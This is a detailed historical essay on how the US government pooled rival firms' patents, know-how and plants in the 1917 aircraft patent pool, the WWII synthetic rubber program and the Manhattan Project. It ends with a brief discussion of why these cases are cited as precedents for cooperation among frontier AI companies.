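# Wartime Pooling of Private Firms in Aircraft, Synthetic Rubber and Atomic Weapons, and Its Relevance to AI

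## Patents, antitrust law and what the companies pooled

The United States government brought private companies, many of them rivals, into a common war effort three times in the twentieth century. In 1917, as the country entered World War I, its aircraft manufacturers agreed to share their patents. During World War II, oil, chemical and tire companies built a synthetic rubber industry in government-funded plants because Japan had cut off most of the natural rubber supply. From 1942, the Manhattan Project, the Army's program to build an atomic bomb, hired DuPont, Union Carbide and many other firms to design and run its factories.

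These programs bear on whether a government can get rival firms to work as one, and what that takes. "Pooling" here means that competing firms share patents, technical knowledge, plants or staff under an agreement. Firms pooled to very different degrees across the three programs, and hardly at all in the bomb project. Patents are the starting point for understanding why firms resist pooling and why it can be illegal.

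### Patents, licenses and pools

A government grants an inventor a patent for a limited time, in return for a public description of the invention. *Patent Pools*, a US Patent Office paper by Clark, Piccolo and colleagues (2000), describes this as a limited property right to keep others from making, using or selling the invention. A patent does not give its owner permission to build anything. Suppose one firm has patented a way of steering an airplane and a second firm has patented an improvement on it. Neither firm can use the improvement without infringing the other's patent. Lawyers call these blocking patents.

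A company that needs to use another's patented invention usually gets a license, which is the owner's permission to use it on agreed terms. A license can be exclusive or open to many users, and it can be free. If the user pays, the payment is called a royalty and is typically a fixed sum per unit or a percentage of sales. In a cross-license, patent owners allow each other to use their patents.

Licensing two firms at a time becomes expensive as the number of firms grows. Bittlingmayer (1988) calculates in *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* that *n* firms form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and, if each firm holds a single patent, may have to negotiate and monitor *n*(*n* − 1) royalty schedules. For the eight companies that founded the aircraft pool, that makes 28 pairs and up to 56 schedules. Besides delay and cost, there is the risk of hold-up, in which a patent owner uses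 the threat of a lawsuit to block production or extract a high royalty. If a product needs every one of the patents, any single owner can stop all the others and hold out for a share of the gains far larger than the invention's contribution.

A patent pool replaces these separate bargains with a single agreement. Several owners license their patents to all members on fixed terms, sometimes through a separate body that collects the fees and pays them out. Pools had existed for decades by 1917. Clark and colleagues trace them to the sewing machine makers, who formed one of the first in 1856.

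Bittlingmayer argues that a firm will let its rivals use its patents for free when it gains more from free use of their patents than it loses by not charging for its own. Suppose there are three firms, and each firm's patents are worth 1 to each of the other two. If they all share freely, each firm gets 2. If they charge royalties instead, some of the value is lost, because owners cannot tailor a price perfectly to each user and the price deters some use. Suppose each owner collects three-eighths of the value of its patents to others, the users keep another three-eighths, and the remaining quarter is lost. Each firm then gets 0.75 in royalties and 0.75 from using the others' patents, for a total of 1.5, so all three are better off in the pool.

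The same arithmetic shows which firms will refuse free exchange. If a firm's patents are worth *S* to the others and theirs are worth *G* to it, then with the shares above it prefers free exchange only if ⅜*S* < ⅝*G*, so *G* has to be more than 60 percent of *S*. A firm that owns one patent everybody needs, and needs little from anyone else, does better by charging. The Wright-Martin Company, which held the Wright brothers' patent in 1917, was in roughly that position, and it joined the aircraft pool only in return for a royalty and after Congress had acted against it.

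### Why agreements among rivals are risky

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade and firms from monopolizing a market. The central American statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Its first section outlaws "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Taken literally, that would cover an ordinary business partnership, but the Supreme Court decided long ago that the act bans only unreasonable restraints.

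Courts treat some agreements as illegal per se, which means they accept no justification for them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares enforcement with the Justice Department, lists price fixing, bid rigging and the division of markets as examples. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The result depends heavily on the facts, so a company may not be able to predict it. If an agreement turns out to be price fixing, the penalties now include up to ten years in prison and fines of up to $100 million for a company, or twice the gain or loss from the offense.

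Patent pools have always been hard to fit into antitrust law, because a patent is a lawful monopoly and a pool is an agreement among competitors about how to use several of them. A pool's effect on competition depends largely on which patents it contains. If the patents are complements, each covering a different part of the same machine, the pool removes an obstacle to production and, by widely accepted standards, does not harm competition. In Bittlingmayer's account, a pool is flagrantly abusive when makers of the same product combine patents that ought to compete and then set royalties or prices as a cartel would.

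The Supreme Court came to this distinction gradually. Clark and colleagues describe a period in the early 1900s when courts left patent licensing practically immune from the Sherman Act. That period ended in 1912 with the *Standard Sanitary* case, in which the Court dissolved a pool that had fixed prices and locked out unlicensed manufacturers. In 1931, however, the Court upheld an exchange of gasoline patents among oil companies, including the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey, which later became the central firm in the rubber program. In 1945 it broke up a pool of glass manufacturers that covered 94 percent of the country's glass production and had kept prices unreasonably high.

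The aircraft makers signed their agreement five years after the Court had shown that a pool could be illegal, while the rubber companies had a more favorable precedent when they signed theirs. War made pooling easier to defend, but it did not settle whether the firms were serving the country or dividing up an industry, and both groups drew suspicion. The historical paper *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma* recounts that critics immediately attacked the aircraft pool as an "Air Trust" that violated the Sherman Act. In July 1942 Thurman Arnold, the government's chief antitrust lawyer, warned that a circle of oil companies was steering the rubber program toward its own postwar advantage.

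### What firms can share, and what makes them do it

Patents are the easiest thing to pool because the invention is already public and the owner only has to sign a promise not to sue.

Technical knowledge is harder to pool than patents. Solo (1959), in *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for a Senate subcommittee, points out that some of what the wartime rubber plants needed was secret and could not be patented, such as the formulas for compounding rubber with other ingredients. A firm must actively hand over this kind of knowledge. Solo found that under the agreements on raw materials, a company had to know that another held particular data before it could ask for them, which put newcomers at a disadvantage. Some of the knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people hold it from practice and documents do not fully convey it.

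That is one reason to share staff. The engineering company M. W. Kellogg set up a separate corporation, Kellex, for its secret work on uranium, and Kellex recruited experts on valves, compressors, seals and electric power plants. By 1944, it had nearly 3,700 employees, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014). Firms can also share plants, or run plants for a common owner. In World War II, the United States used government-owned, contractor-operated plants, which the state paid for and a private firm ran under contract. This spared the firm the risk of building a factory that might be worthless after the war.

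The government had several ways to get firms to take part, and it usually combined them. The simplest was to pay them. It offered flat royalties for the use of patents in the rubber program, and in the bomb project it commonly used cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, under which the government repays all allowed costs and adds a fee set in advance.

The government could back its offers of payment with a legal threat. In 1917 Congress passed legislation that would have applied condemnation, the compulsory taking of property for public use with payment, to the aircraft patents. Bittlingmayer thinks this threat probably explains both the timing of the pool and its fairly modest royalties. The officials in charge of rubber could conceivably have seized American companies' patents too. Solo judges that the companies would have resisted strongly, and the government negotiated instead, although it did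 seize German-owned patents. For the bomb project, the government used condemnation to take the land for the three main sites and gave some residents only 30 days to leave, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*

Immunity addressed a different fear, that of liability. A manufacturer that joined the aircraft pool was free of other members' claims for past infringement. *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, a history of the Wright patent fight, describes this term as especially valuable to the Curtiss company. In the bomb project, the important protection was an indemnity, the government's promise to cover losses or damages that a contractor would otherwise owe.

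Finally, the government appealed to duty. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told DuPont's managers in October 1942 that the outcome of the war might depend on their taking the plutonium work. DuPont took it for a fee of one dollar. Patriotism was part of DuPont's motive, but OSTI's *DuPont Company*, a history from the US Department of Energy, also gives a commercial one. Critics had called the company a "merchant of death" after World War I, and its leaders feared new charges of profiteering. The government also covered DuPont's costs and indemnified it against losses, so the work did not expose the company to a large financial risk.

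### The three programs side by side

| | Aircraft patent pool | Synthetic rubber program | Manhattan Project contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dates** | 1917–1975 | 1941–1955 | 1942–1947 |
| **Main firms** | Wright-Martin, Curtiss and six other founding members | Standard Oil (New Jersey), Goodyear, Goodrich, Firestone, U.S. Rubber; other oil and chemical firms | DuPont, Union Carbide, Tennessee Eastman, Stone & Webster, Kellex, Westinghouse, Mallinckrodt |
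| **What they pooled** | Patents on aircraft structures | Patents, technical knowledge and research results | Little directly; the Army divided the tasks among them |
| **Who owned the plants** | The companies | The federal government; companies ran them | Mostly the federal government; some work took place in companies' own facilities |

The aircraft pool was the narrowest arrangement. It covered 130 patents in its first year and left out engines and instruments. Members kept their own factories and went on competing for orders.

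The rubber program went furthest in getting rival companies to work together. Its agreements covered patents and secret know-how, and the government also paid for research by companies and universities. The educational site PSLC calls the information-sharing agreement among Standard Oil and the four big tire companies the first in which so many American firms shared trade secrets. Solo thought the exchange worked well enough among the few large firms but badly for everyone else. Morris (2017), in *The American Synthetic Rubber Research Program*, concludes that the joint research was ultimately a failure.

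The bomb project is the most famous of the three but the weakest example of pooling. At its electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated the kind of uranium that a bomb needs, each firm had its own job and the Army coordinated the work. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), Stone & Webster designed and built the plant, Tennessee Eastman operated it, and Westinghouse, Allis-Chalmers, Chapman Valve and General Electric supplied the equipment. A university laboratory in Berkeley provided the experimental data. DuPont insisted on complete control of the plutonium work. The government was more a single very large customer than a broker among competitors, and it had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war.

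### Why the cases come up in debates about AI

People who want AI companies to combine their efforts for safety or national security cite these programs as precedents. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models of their time. Felstead argues that competition may push these companies to neglect safety, that fear of antitrust suits discourages them from cooperating, and that they could usefully share test methods, accident reports and computing capacity. Computing capacity, meaning the specialized chips used to train and run models and the data centers that house and power them, is the closest AI equivalent to the wartime plants. A company's other major asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Weights can be stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing capacity can run the model. Leading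 companies mostly keep their weights secret, so the weights resemble the rubber makers' compounding formulas more than the Wright patent, and an agreement not to sue over patents would not give rivals access to them.

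## 1906–1917: The aircraft patent dispute and the agreement that ended it

The aircraft pool grew out of a dispute over how to keep an airplane level. An airplane can tip to either side in flight, and the pilot needs a way to bring the low wing back up. Orville and Wilbur Wright did this by twisting the wings in opposite directions, so that one side gained lift and the other lost it. They first flew with the system in 1903 and received a patent on it in 1906. Bittlingmayer notes that they claimed any system that moved the outer edges of the wings in opposite directions, whether or not the wings twisted.

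Glenn Curtiss, a builder and racer of motorcycles, came to aviation because he could make light, powerful engines. He belonged to a group around Alexander Graham Bell that knew of the Wright patent but doubted its method of twisting the wing. Bell suggested using hinged flaps instead, now called ailerons, which French builders had already tried. Curtiss used them in his successful flights of 1908, and by 1915 they were on every airplane. The legal question was whether the flap was a separate invention or only another way of doing what the Wrights had patented.

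The Wrights sued Curtiss in 1909. Judge John Hazel, of the federal court in New York, sided with them in 1910 and again in 1913, when he held that theirs was a pioneer patent. Courts interpret such patents broadly because they open up a field, and under this broad interpretation the Wrights' patent covered ailerons. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 1914.

Curtiss stayed in business after losing. Henry Ford introduced him to W. Benton Crisp, the lawyer who had defended Ford in the suit over George Selden's patent on the automobile. Crisp had Curtiss make a small change to how the ailerons worked, which forced the Wright company to begin a new suit. Curtiss also rebuilt an older flying machine by Samuel Langley, hoping to prove that someone had built an airplane capable of flight before the Wrights did, but he never had to use that defense in court.

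### The royalty demands

In October 1915 Orville Wright sold the company and its patents to a group of New York investors. They merged it with two other manufacturers to form Wright-Martin and began trying to recover what they had paid for the patent. Roland's *Model Research* (1985), a history of the government's aeronautics committee, puts that price at more than $1 million, while *The Patent Pool*, a chapter of the online history *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, puts it between $250,000 and $500,000.

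On 18 December 1916 Wright-Martin wrote to the major manufacturers asking for 5 percent of the price of every airplane they sold, with a minimum of $10,000 a year. Because of the minimum, a firm with sales below $200,000 would have owed more than 5 percent, and one with sales of $50,000 would have owed 20 percent. Bittlingmayer puts the demand at $1,000 per airplane and adds that some firms paid it. The two figures are compatible, since 5 percent of a $20,000 airplane is $1,000, and a firm that built ten airplanes a year and owed the minimum would also have owed $1,000 for each.

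Curtiss also wanted royalties, based on a patent he received in 1916 for a flying boat with wing flaps. Roland thinks Curtiss was partly retaliating against the Wright patent and that the royalties he charged were already making airplanes prohibitively expensive. Anyone who built an ordinary airplane with ailerons therefore faced royalty claims from two patent owners.

The Army and Navy expected to pay these royalties through higher prices, just as they began to want large numbers of airplanes. In the eight years before 1916, the Army ordered 59 airplanes. In 1916 it ordered 366, of which it received 64.

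### From a threat to an agreement

In January 1917 Franklin D. Roosevelt, then acting Secretary of the Navy, and the acting Secretary of War took the problem to the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a forerunner of NASA. Congress had created NACA in 1915 to guide research on flight, and the committee had no authority over the aircraft business. But its leading figure, Charles Walcott, headed the Smithsonian Institution and was known for getting things done in Washington.

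The committee first considered asking Congress for a compulsory license, meaning one that a patent owner has to grant. Michael Pupin, a member, proposed this on 11 January, according to minutes quoted by Roland. On 1 February the committee decided instead to recommend that the government buy the basic patents. Wright-Martin's representatives said they were willing to sell. At the same meeting someone suggested a cross-license like the one the automobile makers had adopted after the fight over the Selden patent.

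Walcott wrote to President Wilson on 5 February to ask for $1 million. Within little more than a month, Congress had added the money to a naval appropriations bill. The bill let the Secretaries of War and the Navy obtain whatever patents they thought necessary "by purchase, condemnation, donation, or otherwise".

Now that the government could take the patents without their owners' consent, the committee met the manufacturers on 22 March. Walcott told them that legal action was a last resort and proposed a cross-license. Each maker would pay $200 per airplane, of which $135 would go to Wright-Martin, $40 to Curtiss and $25 to an association of manufacturers. The fee and its split therefore predate the United States' entry into the war. The draft set no dollar limit on the two companies' payments, although Curtiss could not receive more in total than Wright-Martin had received. Two days later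 Walcott admitted to the Secretary of War that the committee could not estimate what the two companies would earn. He suggested that the government might prefer to pay them $1 million each, twice what Congress had provided.

The declaration of war in April changed these calculations. Walcott had expected the services to need 4,000 airplanes a year by 1919, which would have earned Wright-Martin $540,000 a year. British and French missions then arrived and described how fast their forces were losing aircraft. According to the Manufacturers Aircraft Association's *Aircraft Year Book* (1919), the requirement rose to 20,000 airplanes, which would have earned Wright-Martin $2.7 million. The talks among the manufacturers broke down over the terms.

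The committee restarted the negotiations by adding two lawyers to its patents subcommittee: Crisp, who was representing Curtiss, and one from Wright-Martin to balance him. On 14 June it resolved to cap the royalties at $2 million. Wright-Martin and Curtiss agreed to a pool that month and, according to *The Patent Pool*, immediately received government contracts worth millions of dollars. The other large makers joined in July. On 24 July 1917, Wright-Martin, Curtiss, Burgess, Thomas-Morse, Aeromarine, Sturtevant, Standard Aircraft and L.W.F. Engineering founded the Manufacturers Aircraft Association to run the agreement. The government never spent the $1 million.

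### What the members signed

Any reputable manufacturer with government aircraft work could join the association by paying an entrance fee, which Bittlingmayer gives as $1,000. For the first five years, members handed control to three trustees: Crisp for Wright-Martin and Curtiss, Albert Flint of L.W.F. for the other companies, and Joseph Ames, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University and a member of the NACA, as the neutral trustee.

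Members dropped their past infringement claims against one another and licensed all their airplane patents, including any they acquired later, to every other member. A member could also license outsiders, but not on better terms than members received. It could leave the association, but the patents it had already contributed stayed in the pool, so no company could benefit for a few years and then withdraw an essential patent.

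Bittlingmayer confirms the $200 fee and its division into $135, $40 and $25, citing the text of the agreement as Congress reprinted it in 1936. Wright-Martin was to receive its $135 per airplane until it had collected $2 million or its patent expired in May 1923, whichever came first. Curtiss would then receive $175 per airplane instead of $40, until it too had collected $2 million or its own patent expired in 1933. The association could spend its $25 on running costs, buying patents and developing aviation, and had to return any surplus to its members.

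The cap was $2 million for each of the two companies, as Bittlingmayer and *Clearing Away All Obstacles*, an October 1917 newspaper report on the Attorney General's approval of the pool, both state. Roland's wording could also mean $2 million for the two together.

Under another clause, if the government wanted one company to build another's airplane, the builder owed the designer 1 percent of the purchase price, up to $50,000 for any one model. In return, the designer had to supply full plans and specifications. This clause mattered in 1917 because an automobile company that had never built an airplane needed drawings at least as much as permission. The members later dropped the payment.

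Members could use one another's new patents for free, but an owner could claim a royalty if the invention did something "not before known to the art", if it made a known but unused idea commercially practical for the first time, or if it was a radical departure from earlier practice. A high purchase price or development cost could also justify payment. Bittlingmayer thinks the aim was to define a patentable advance more narrowly than the Patent Office did. A board of three arbitrators decided which patents qualified and what they earned. The association's directors chose one arbitrator, the member making the claim chose another, and those two chose the third. Nobody could appeal the board's decisions to the courts. Disputes between members went through a similar procedure, so the agreement replaced the kind of litigation that had occupied the Wrights and Curtiss since 1909.

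### The sum for 10,000 airplanes

The members owed $2 million on 10,000 airplanes. Wright-Martin received $1.35 million of that, Curtiss $400,000 and the association $250,000. Wright-Martin alone would have collected $10 million at the $1,000 per airplane it had been demanding.

In April 1918 the members signed a supplement that halved the royalties for the duration of the war. This affected the two patent owners as follows:

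| | Original royalty per airplane | On 10,000 airplanes | Royalty after the cut | On 10,000 airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wright-Martin** | $135 | $1,350,000 | $67.50 | $675,000 |
| **Curtiss** | $40 | $400,000 | $20 | $200,000 |
| **Both** | $175 | $1,750,000 | $87.50 | $875,000 |

The cut also meant that more airplanes had to be built before either company reached its cap. At the original rate, Wright-Martin would reach $2 million after 14,815 airplanes. Curtiss would have received about $593,000 by then and, at $175 per airplane, would need roughly 8,000 more to reach its own cap. At the halved rate, Wright-Martin would need almost 30,000 airplanes. The delay was more serious for Wright-Martin because its patent had only five years left, while the Curtiss patent had fifteen.

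Bittlingmayer reports, from testimony to Congress, that each company had received its full $2 million by 1933. The figure for Wright-Martin is hard to reconcile with the association's count of 13,943 airplanes by the end of 1918. Even at the full $135 each, royalties on that many airplanes would have come to only $1.88 million. Royalties the government paid on airplanes from outside the association may account for some of the difference.

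### Had patents really blocked production?

In the traditional account, patents had paralyzed the industry or were about to, and the pool freed it. Roland writes that actual and threatened lawsuits had frightened many manufacturers out of the field and that the Wright-Martin demand brought the rest to an impasse. A naval aviation chronology on HistoryCentral credits the association with removing a large obstacle to expanding production.

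Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, reject this account almost entirely. They argue that manufacturers faced no patent barriers, and that government officials invented the hold-up to persuade Congress to authorize condemnation of the patents, then used the threat of condemnation to force royalties down. In their view, the pool was a means for the government to use its power as a monopsonist, a buyer so dominant that it can push prices below what sellers would get if several customers were competing. The government was going to buy most of the airplanes, so it would bear most of the royalties, and unlike an ordinary customer it could also take the patents.

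They have a good deal of evidence. In *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (Oxford University Press, 2014), they point out that the Wrights licensed their patent early and widely, and never used their court victory to stop Curtiss from manufacturing. *The Patent Wars*, an online article that summarizes their research, adds that production, investment and patenting were all rising before 1917, and that manufacturers repeatedly told the government they could fill larger orders. The 5 percent royalty was not unusually high either. European aircraft makers typically paid more, and the US military was paying 18 percent on machine guns.

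Curtiss's sales are consistent with this. The company was the main target of the Wright suits, yet it sold $6 million worth of airplanes in 1915 and had $11 million in orders by October 1916. Walcott himself gave the manufacturers a simpler explanation for the industry's small size before then, telling them in March 1917 that the Army had hardly ordered any airplanes.

Matt Levy, a patent lawyer for a trade association of computer and communications companies, replied to Katznelson and Howells in *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (Patent Progress, 2015). By his account, they doubt that Wright-Martin ever made its demand, because they trace the story to two unreliable government letters. Levy found the demand in the *New York Times* of 19 December 1916, which quoted Wright-Martin's president as saying that firms unable to pay $10,000 "cannot make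 good airplanes". The trade paper *Aero World* wrote that the terms would be prohibitive for most American builders. Levy also cites a 1914 newspaper that described aviation as dormant since the ruling for the Wrights. Both sides were thinking of the patent law of their own day, and each accused the other of drawing the wrong lesson for it.

Levy's evidence shows that the demand was real and that people in the business feared it, but not that anyone stopped building airplanes because of it. The condemnation law came less than three months after the letters, and the country was at war less than four months after them, so there was too little time to see whether the demand would be ruinous or harmless.

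The traditional account is stronger for companies that were not yet making airplanes. The government needed the automobile factories to get 20,000 airplanes. According to the Manufacturers Aircraft Association, the automobile makers remembered the Selden case and were wary of contracts that might draw them into the unsettled aircraft suits. The association had an interest in making its pool look necessary, but the fear is plausible. Curtiss had had eight years to adapt to litigation, while a newcomer would have taken on the risk all at once. Rising output among the established makers does not show that newcomers were undeterred. Patents probably had not stopped production by early 1917, but they could well have slowed the expansion that the war required.

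The two camps disagree less about the price than they appear to. Bittlingmayer accepts the traditional account of the dispute but still attributes the modest royalties to the threat of government action. The camps do disagree about whether the owners got less than the patents were worth. Oxford University Press puts the resulting royalty at 1 percent and contrasts it with the 5 percent that Congress, in the same year, considered fair for a single enemy-owned patent. However, Wright-Martin could collect up to $2 million. That is at least four times what its investors had paid for the patent by the lower estimate of the price, and somewhat less than twice what they had paid by the higher one.

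The cut of 1918 is the best evidence for the monopsony argument. Bittlingmayer records that the Secretary of the Navy had again raised the possibility of condemnation. The companies had first signed under that threat, and within a year the government used it to get a further 50 percent off. The association presented the cut as a saving it had offered the government because output had grown so much, while Roland reads it as a tacit admission that the first terms were too generous.

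### What the law already allowed

The government also had a right to use patented inventions without the owner's agreement. Under an act of 25 June 1910, the owner could sue in the Court of Claims for reasonable compensation for unlicensed use, but could not make the government stop using the invention.

The 1910 act did not clearly protect private contractors, who built most of the airplanes. In March 1918 the Supreme Court held, in a case about ship turbines, that a firm building for the government could still be liable for infringement. Congress changed this on 1 July 1918. If a contractor made or used a patented invention for the United States, the patent owner now had to sue the government instead of the contractor.

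From that date no patent owner could block military production, with or without a pool. If the amendment had been in force in early 1917, the case for threatening Wright-Martin with condemnation would have been much weaker. But the manufacturers had signed almost a year before the amendment, when they still had reason to fear a suit.

Even the amended law was a poor substitute for the agreement in some respects. A manufacturer could still bear the cost, because government contracts customarily included a "save harmless" clause that passed any award by the Court of Claims back to the company that had built the airplane. The amount was also unknown until the court ruled, which could take many years, whereas a member of the pool knew in 1917 that it owed $200. In *Martin v. United States*, the holder of a 1919 patent on retractable landing gear was still in court in the second half of the 1930s,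 and he was awarded nothing. The judges found some of his claims invalid and others not infringed. They also held that the Navy had acquired a license to the main features in 1920, when it paid him $6,000 for a set of drawings and a sample.

The statutes applied only to work for the United States. An American company still needed a license to sell airplanes to a private buyer or to the British government, and the agreement gave it one. The agreement also entitled the company to another member's plans, whereas a patent owner who lost a case in the Court of Claims did not have to hand over its plans.

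## 1917–1975: What the aircraft pool produced and why it was dissolved

The 1917 agreement ended patent suits among the companies that signed it and stayed in force for 58 years, although critics repeatedly called it illegal. The companies were late in delivering the airplanes the government wanted.

On 8 June 1917 the public heard that the United States would build 20,000 airplanes, and that they would decide the war before an American army could be effective in Europe. Congress voted $640 million for the program on 24 July, the day the manufacturers founded their association. According to *Penguins Don't Fly*, the archivist Bradsher's account of the Senate's inquiry into aircraft production, that money ran out and the program needed another $884 million.

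### What the factories delivered

The planners based their expectations on the automobile industry, which was making about 1.5 million cars a year and whose executives dominated the government's Aircraft Production Board. One early plan called for 16,500 combat airplanes by 30 June 1918, according to Taint, in *The Colonel, the Sculptor, and the Supreme Court Justice*, a study of Edward Deeds. Deeds was a businessman whom the Army made a colonel and put in charge of buying aircraft. The planners chose the DH-4, a British light bomber, to be fitted with an American engine that did not yet exist.

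The first 154 DH-4s were due by November 1917, but the factories had delivered none. Nine arrived in February 1918. That month Deeds announced that combat airplanes were on their way to France, but the few finished ones had gone to American airfields for testing. Production in quantity began in May, and monthly output reached 653 DH-4s in September and 1,097 in October. The association's count of 13,943 airplanes by the end of 1918 includes trainers, so it overstates combat production. By the day after the Armistice, the government had canceled 89 percent of the 23,621 airplanes still on order.

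Taint traces the delays mainly to the belief that building an airplane was much like building a car. Airplanes needed far more work by skilled craftsmen. Their frames required long, straight-grained pieces of spruce, and early in the program a single airplane could use 5,000 feet of rough lumber. Labor trouble in the forests of the Pacific Northwest led the Army to set up its own spruce division. The Irish supplier of linen for the wings could not meet demand, so the Army had to develop a cotton substitute and a special varnish.

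The manufacturers also lacked drawings. Britain did not provide a complete set for the DH-4, and the sample airplane that arrived in July 1917 had no landing gear or weapons. Deeds sent it to Dayton Wright, a company he had helped found a few months earlier, so no other firm had access to the only DH-4 in the country. Dayton Wright took about three months to build a copy by hand. The patent pool was little help with this problem because it obliged members to supply plans only for their own designs.

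### The Liberty engine

The Liberty engine was the closest the aircraft program came to pooling staff and plants. It had nothing to do with the patent pool, which excluded engines.

Howard Coffin of the Hudson Motor Car Company, who headed the Aircraft Production Board, set the requirements with Deeds. According to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *Notes on the Liberty Aircraft Engine*, the engine had to be lighter and slightly more powerful than the Rolls-Royce Eagle, and conservative in design. Standard cylinders and valves would let the government use versions of it in everything from trainers to heavy bombers. The board chose the engineers Jesse Vincent of Packard and Elbert Hall of Hall-Scott for the job. Both companies had been working on their own aircraft engines, and Deeds persuaded the two men to set those aside and work together.

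They met in Deeds's suite at the Willard Hotel in Washington on 29 May 1917 and had finished the basic design by the afternoon of 4 June, according to the Antique and Classic Boat Society's *Liberty Power and the Wooden Boat*. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society says the session began on 31 May and lasted two days or, by some accounts, five. The shorter figures may count only the layout work. The engine they designed was water-cooled, with twelve cylinders and 400 horsepower.

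The War Department ordered 22,500 engines and divided the order among Buick, Ford, Cadillac, Lincoln, Marmon and Packard, according to the Aviation History Online Museum's *Liberty L-12 Aviation Models*. Lincoln owed its existence to the engine. William Durant, the head of General Motors and a pacifist, at first refused to let Cadillac build it, so Cadillac's founder, Henry Leland, quit and started a new company that did. Durant later relented. The Henry Ford's *Research Guide*, from the museum of that name, gives these totals:

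| Maker | Liberty engines built |
|---|---|
| **Packard** | 6,500 |
| **Lincoln** | 6,500 |
| **Ford** | 3,950 |
| **General Motors (Cadillac and Buick)** | 2,528 |
| **Nordyke and Marmon** | 1,000 |
| **Total** | 20,478 |

Ford also made cylinders and found a way to form them from steel tubing instead of boring them out of solid steel. It had delivered 415,377 by the Armistice. Its own engines needed only 47,400, so most of the others must have been for rival companies' engines or for spares.

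Production of the Liberty engine was delayed despite its quick design. According to The Henry Ford, engineers were still settling the design in early 1918, and the engine was ready for production only by the middle of that year. The Liberty went through many configurations. It used an electric ignition system from Delco, a company in which Deeds had a large interest, instead of the magneto that European engines used. Taint writes that this choice forced changes to other parts and caused further delay. Congressional investigators later found no satisfactory evidence that Deeds had ordered the use of the Delco system, but did not doubt that he wanted it. In August 1918 Newton Baker, the Secretary of War, conceded to senators that government publicity had overstated the engine's perfection and the number of airplanes.

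Taint still considers the Liberty engine one of the great production successes of the war. He adds that American companies had already built millions of engines and that an aircraft engine was not very different from a car engine. The car makers could therefore use skills they already had, but those skills helped much less with wings and fuselages.

### Hughes and the "air trust"

By early 1918 the delays had become a scandal. Gutzon Borglum, an aviation enthusiast who later carved Mount Rushmore, reported to President Wilson that dishonesty ran through the whole program. Borglum lost his credibility in May, when a senator produced an affidavit suggesting that he had been seeking an aircraft contract for himself. Wilson then turned to Charles Evans Hughes, a former Supreme Court justice whom he had narrowly beaten in the 1916 election.

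Hughes and an assistant interviewed 280 witnesses and reviewed 17,000 pages of documents. *Probe Reveals No Graft*, a 1918 newspaper report on their findings, lists defective organization and a serious lack of competent direction as the chief causes of the delays. The largest waste came from two types of airplane that the government had abandoned. Hughes did not find the charges of bad faith proved.

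Hughes did recommend a court-martial for Deeds, who had sent private telegrams to Dayton Wright. In one, Deeds told the company that the government could choose a contractor without price competition. An Army board reviewed the case without calling Hughes and decided against a trial, and Baker closed the matter in January 1919. Hughes also wanted the government to prosecute officers who had kept interests in companies. In *Aircraft Production Investigation Pardons* (1918), Wilson's office announced pardons for two officers who were "technically guilty" of breaking the law. One was Vincent, the Liberty's co-designer. The Army had needed people who understood engines and mass production, and most of them came from firms that stood to gain from its orders.

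The Hughes investigation left the patent pool intact. Newspapers had begun to attack the "aircraft trust" in August 1917, weeks after it was founded. In October, Attorney General Thomas Gregory examined the agreement and advised the Secretary of War that it was legal. Bittlingmayer records that three patent lawyers then reviewed it for the Bureau of Aircraft Production and concluded that the Wright and Curtiss patents were valid and the royalties were due. Gregory's opinion carries less weight than a court ruling would, since he belonged to a government that had arranged the pool and urgently wanted airplanes.

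The later inquiries, held in peacetime, reached the same result. James Martin, an aircraft maker outside the association and one of its most persistent critics, sued it under the antitrust laws, and the court dismissed the case. He was also a leading accuser before Florian Lampert's House committee, which began hearings in 1924 and also cleared the pool. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Report Lampert Aircraft Committee* (1926), all nine members, five Republicans and four Democrats, signed the final report. They also recommended that the government stop competing with private companies in building aircraft. In 1935 a federal aviation commission called the agreement "the very antithesis of monopoly". One witness before Congress that year counted at least twenty investigations since 1917.

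### The Wright patent and British surplus

After the war, members used their patents to keep cheap foreign airplanes out of the country, which gave their critics better grounds for complaint. The pool's terms applied only between members, so each could still enforce its patents against outsiders.

The companies were in trouble. Curtiss had laid off 6,000 people, nearly half its peak workforce. American tariff law did not mention airplanes for sale, and an importer bought 350 surplus Curtiss-type trainers in Canada and offered them for about $2,275 each, while Curtiss was asking around $5,000 for a refurbished one. Curtiss sued in May 1919 for infringement of thirteen patents and lost. In 1916 it had sold the British government the right to build the model, and the judge found that the contract did not restrict exports to the United States.

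A much larger threat followed in March 1920, when a British syndicate run by the manufacturer Handley Page bought the British government's surplus of about 10,000 airplanes and 35,000 engines. It paid £1 million, about 1 percent of their original cost. In May a new American company announced plans to import some 3,000 of the airplanes. The Manufacturers Aircraft Association asked Congress for an emergency import duty, arguing that without it the country would lose an industry it needed for defense. The House agreed, but the bill died in the Senate, where one opponent argued that the manufacturers had already received enough public money.

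Congress had declined to restrict airplane imports, but Wright-Martin's successor, the Wright Aeronautical Corporation, did so by enforcing the Wright patent, which it still owned. The British government had bought the British patent in 1916, but that gave it no rights under the American one. Wright Aeronautical sued an importer, the Interallied Aircraft Corporation, and won in June 1920. Under the settlement, Interallied had to stop importing airplanes and pay $8,400 in damages, plus $300 for each remaining airplane it sold. Other European makers also agreed to pay $300 per airplane, more than twice the $135 that Wright-Martin had received for a member's airplane under the original terms of the pool. In April 1921 Wright Aeronautical won a permanent injunction against Handley Page and the syndicate.

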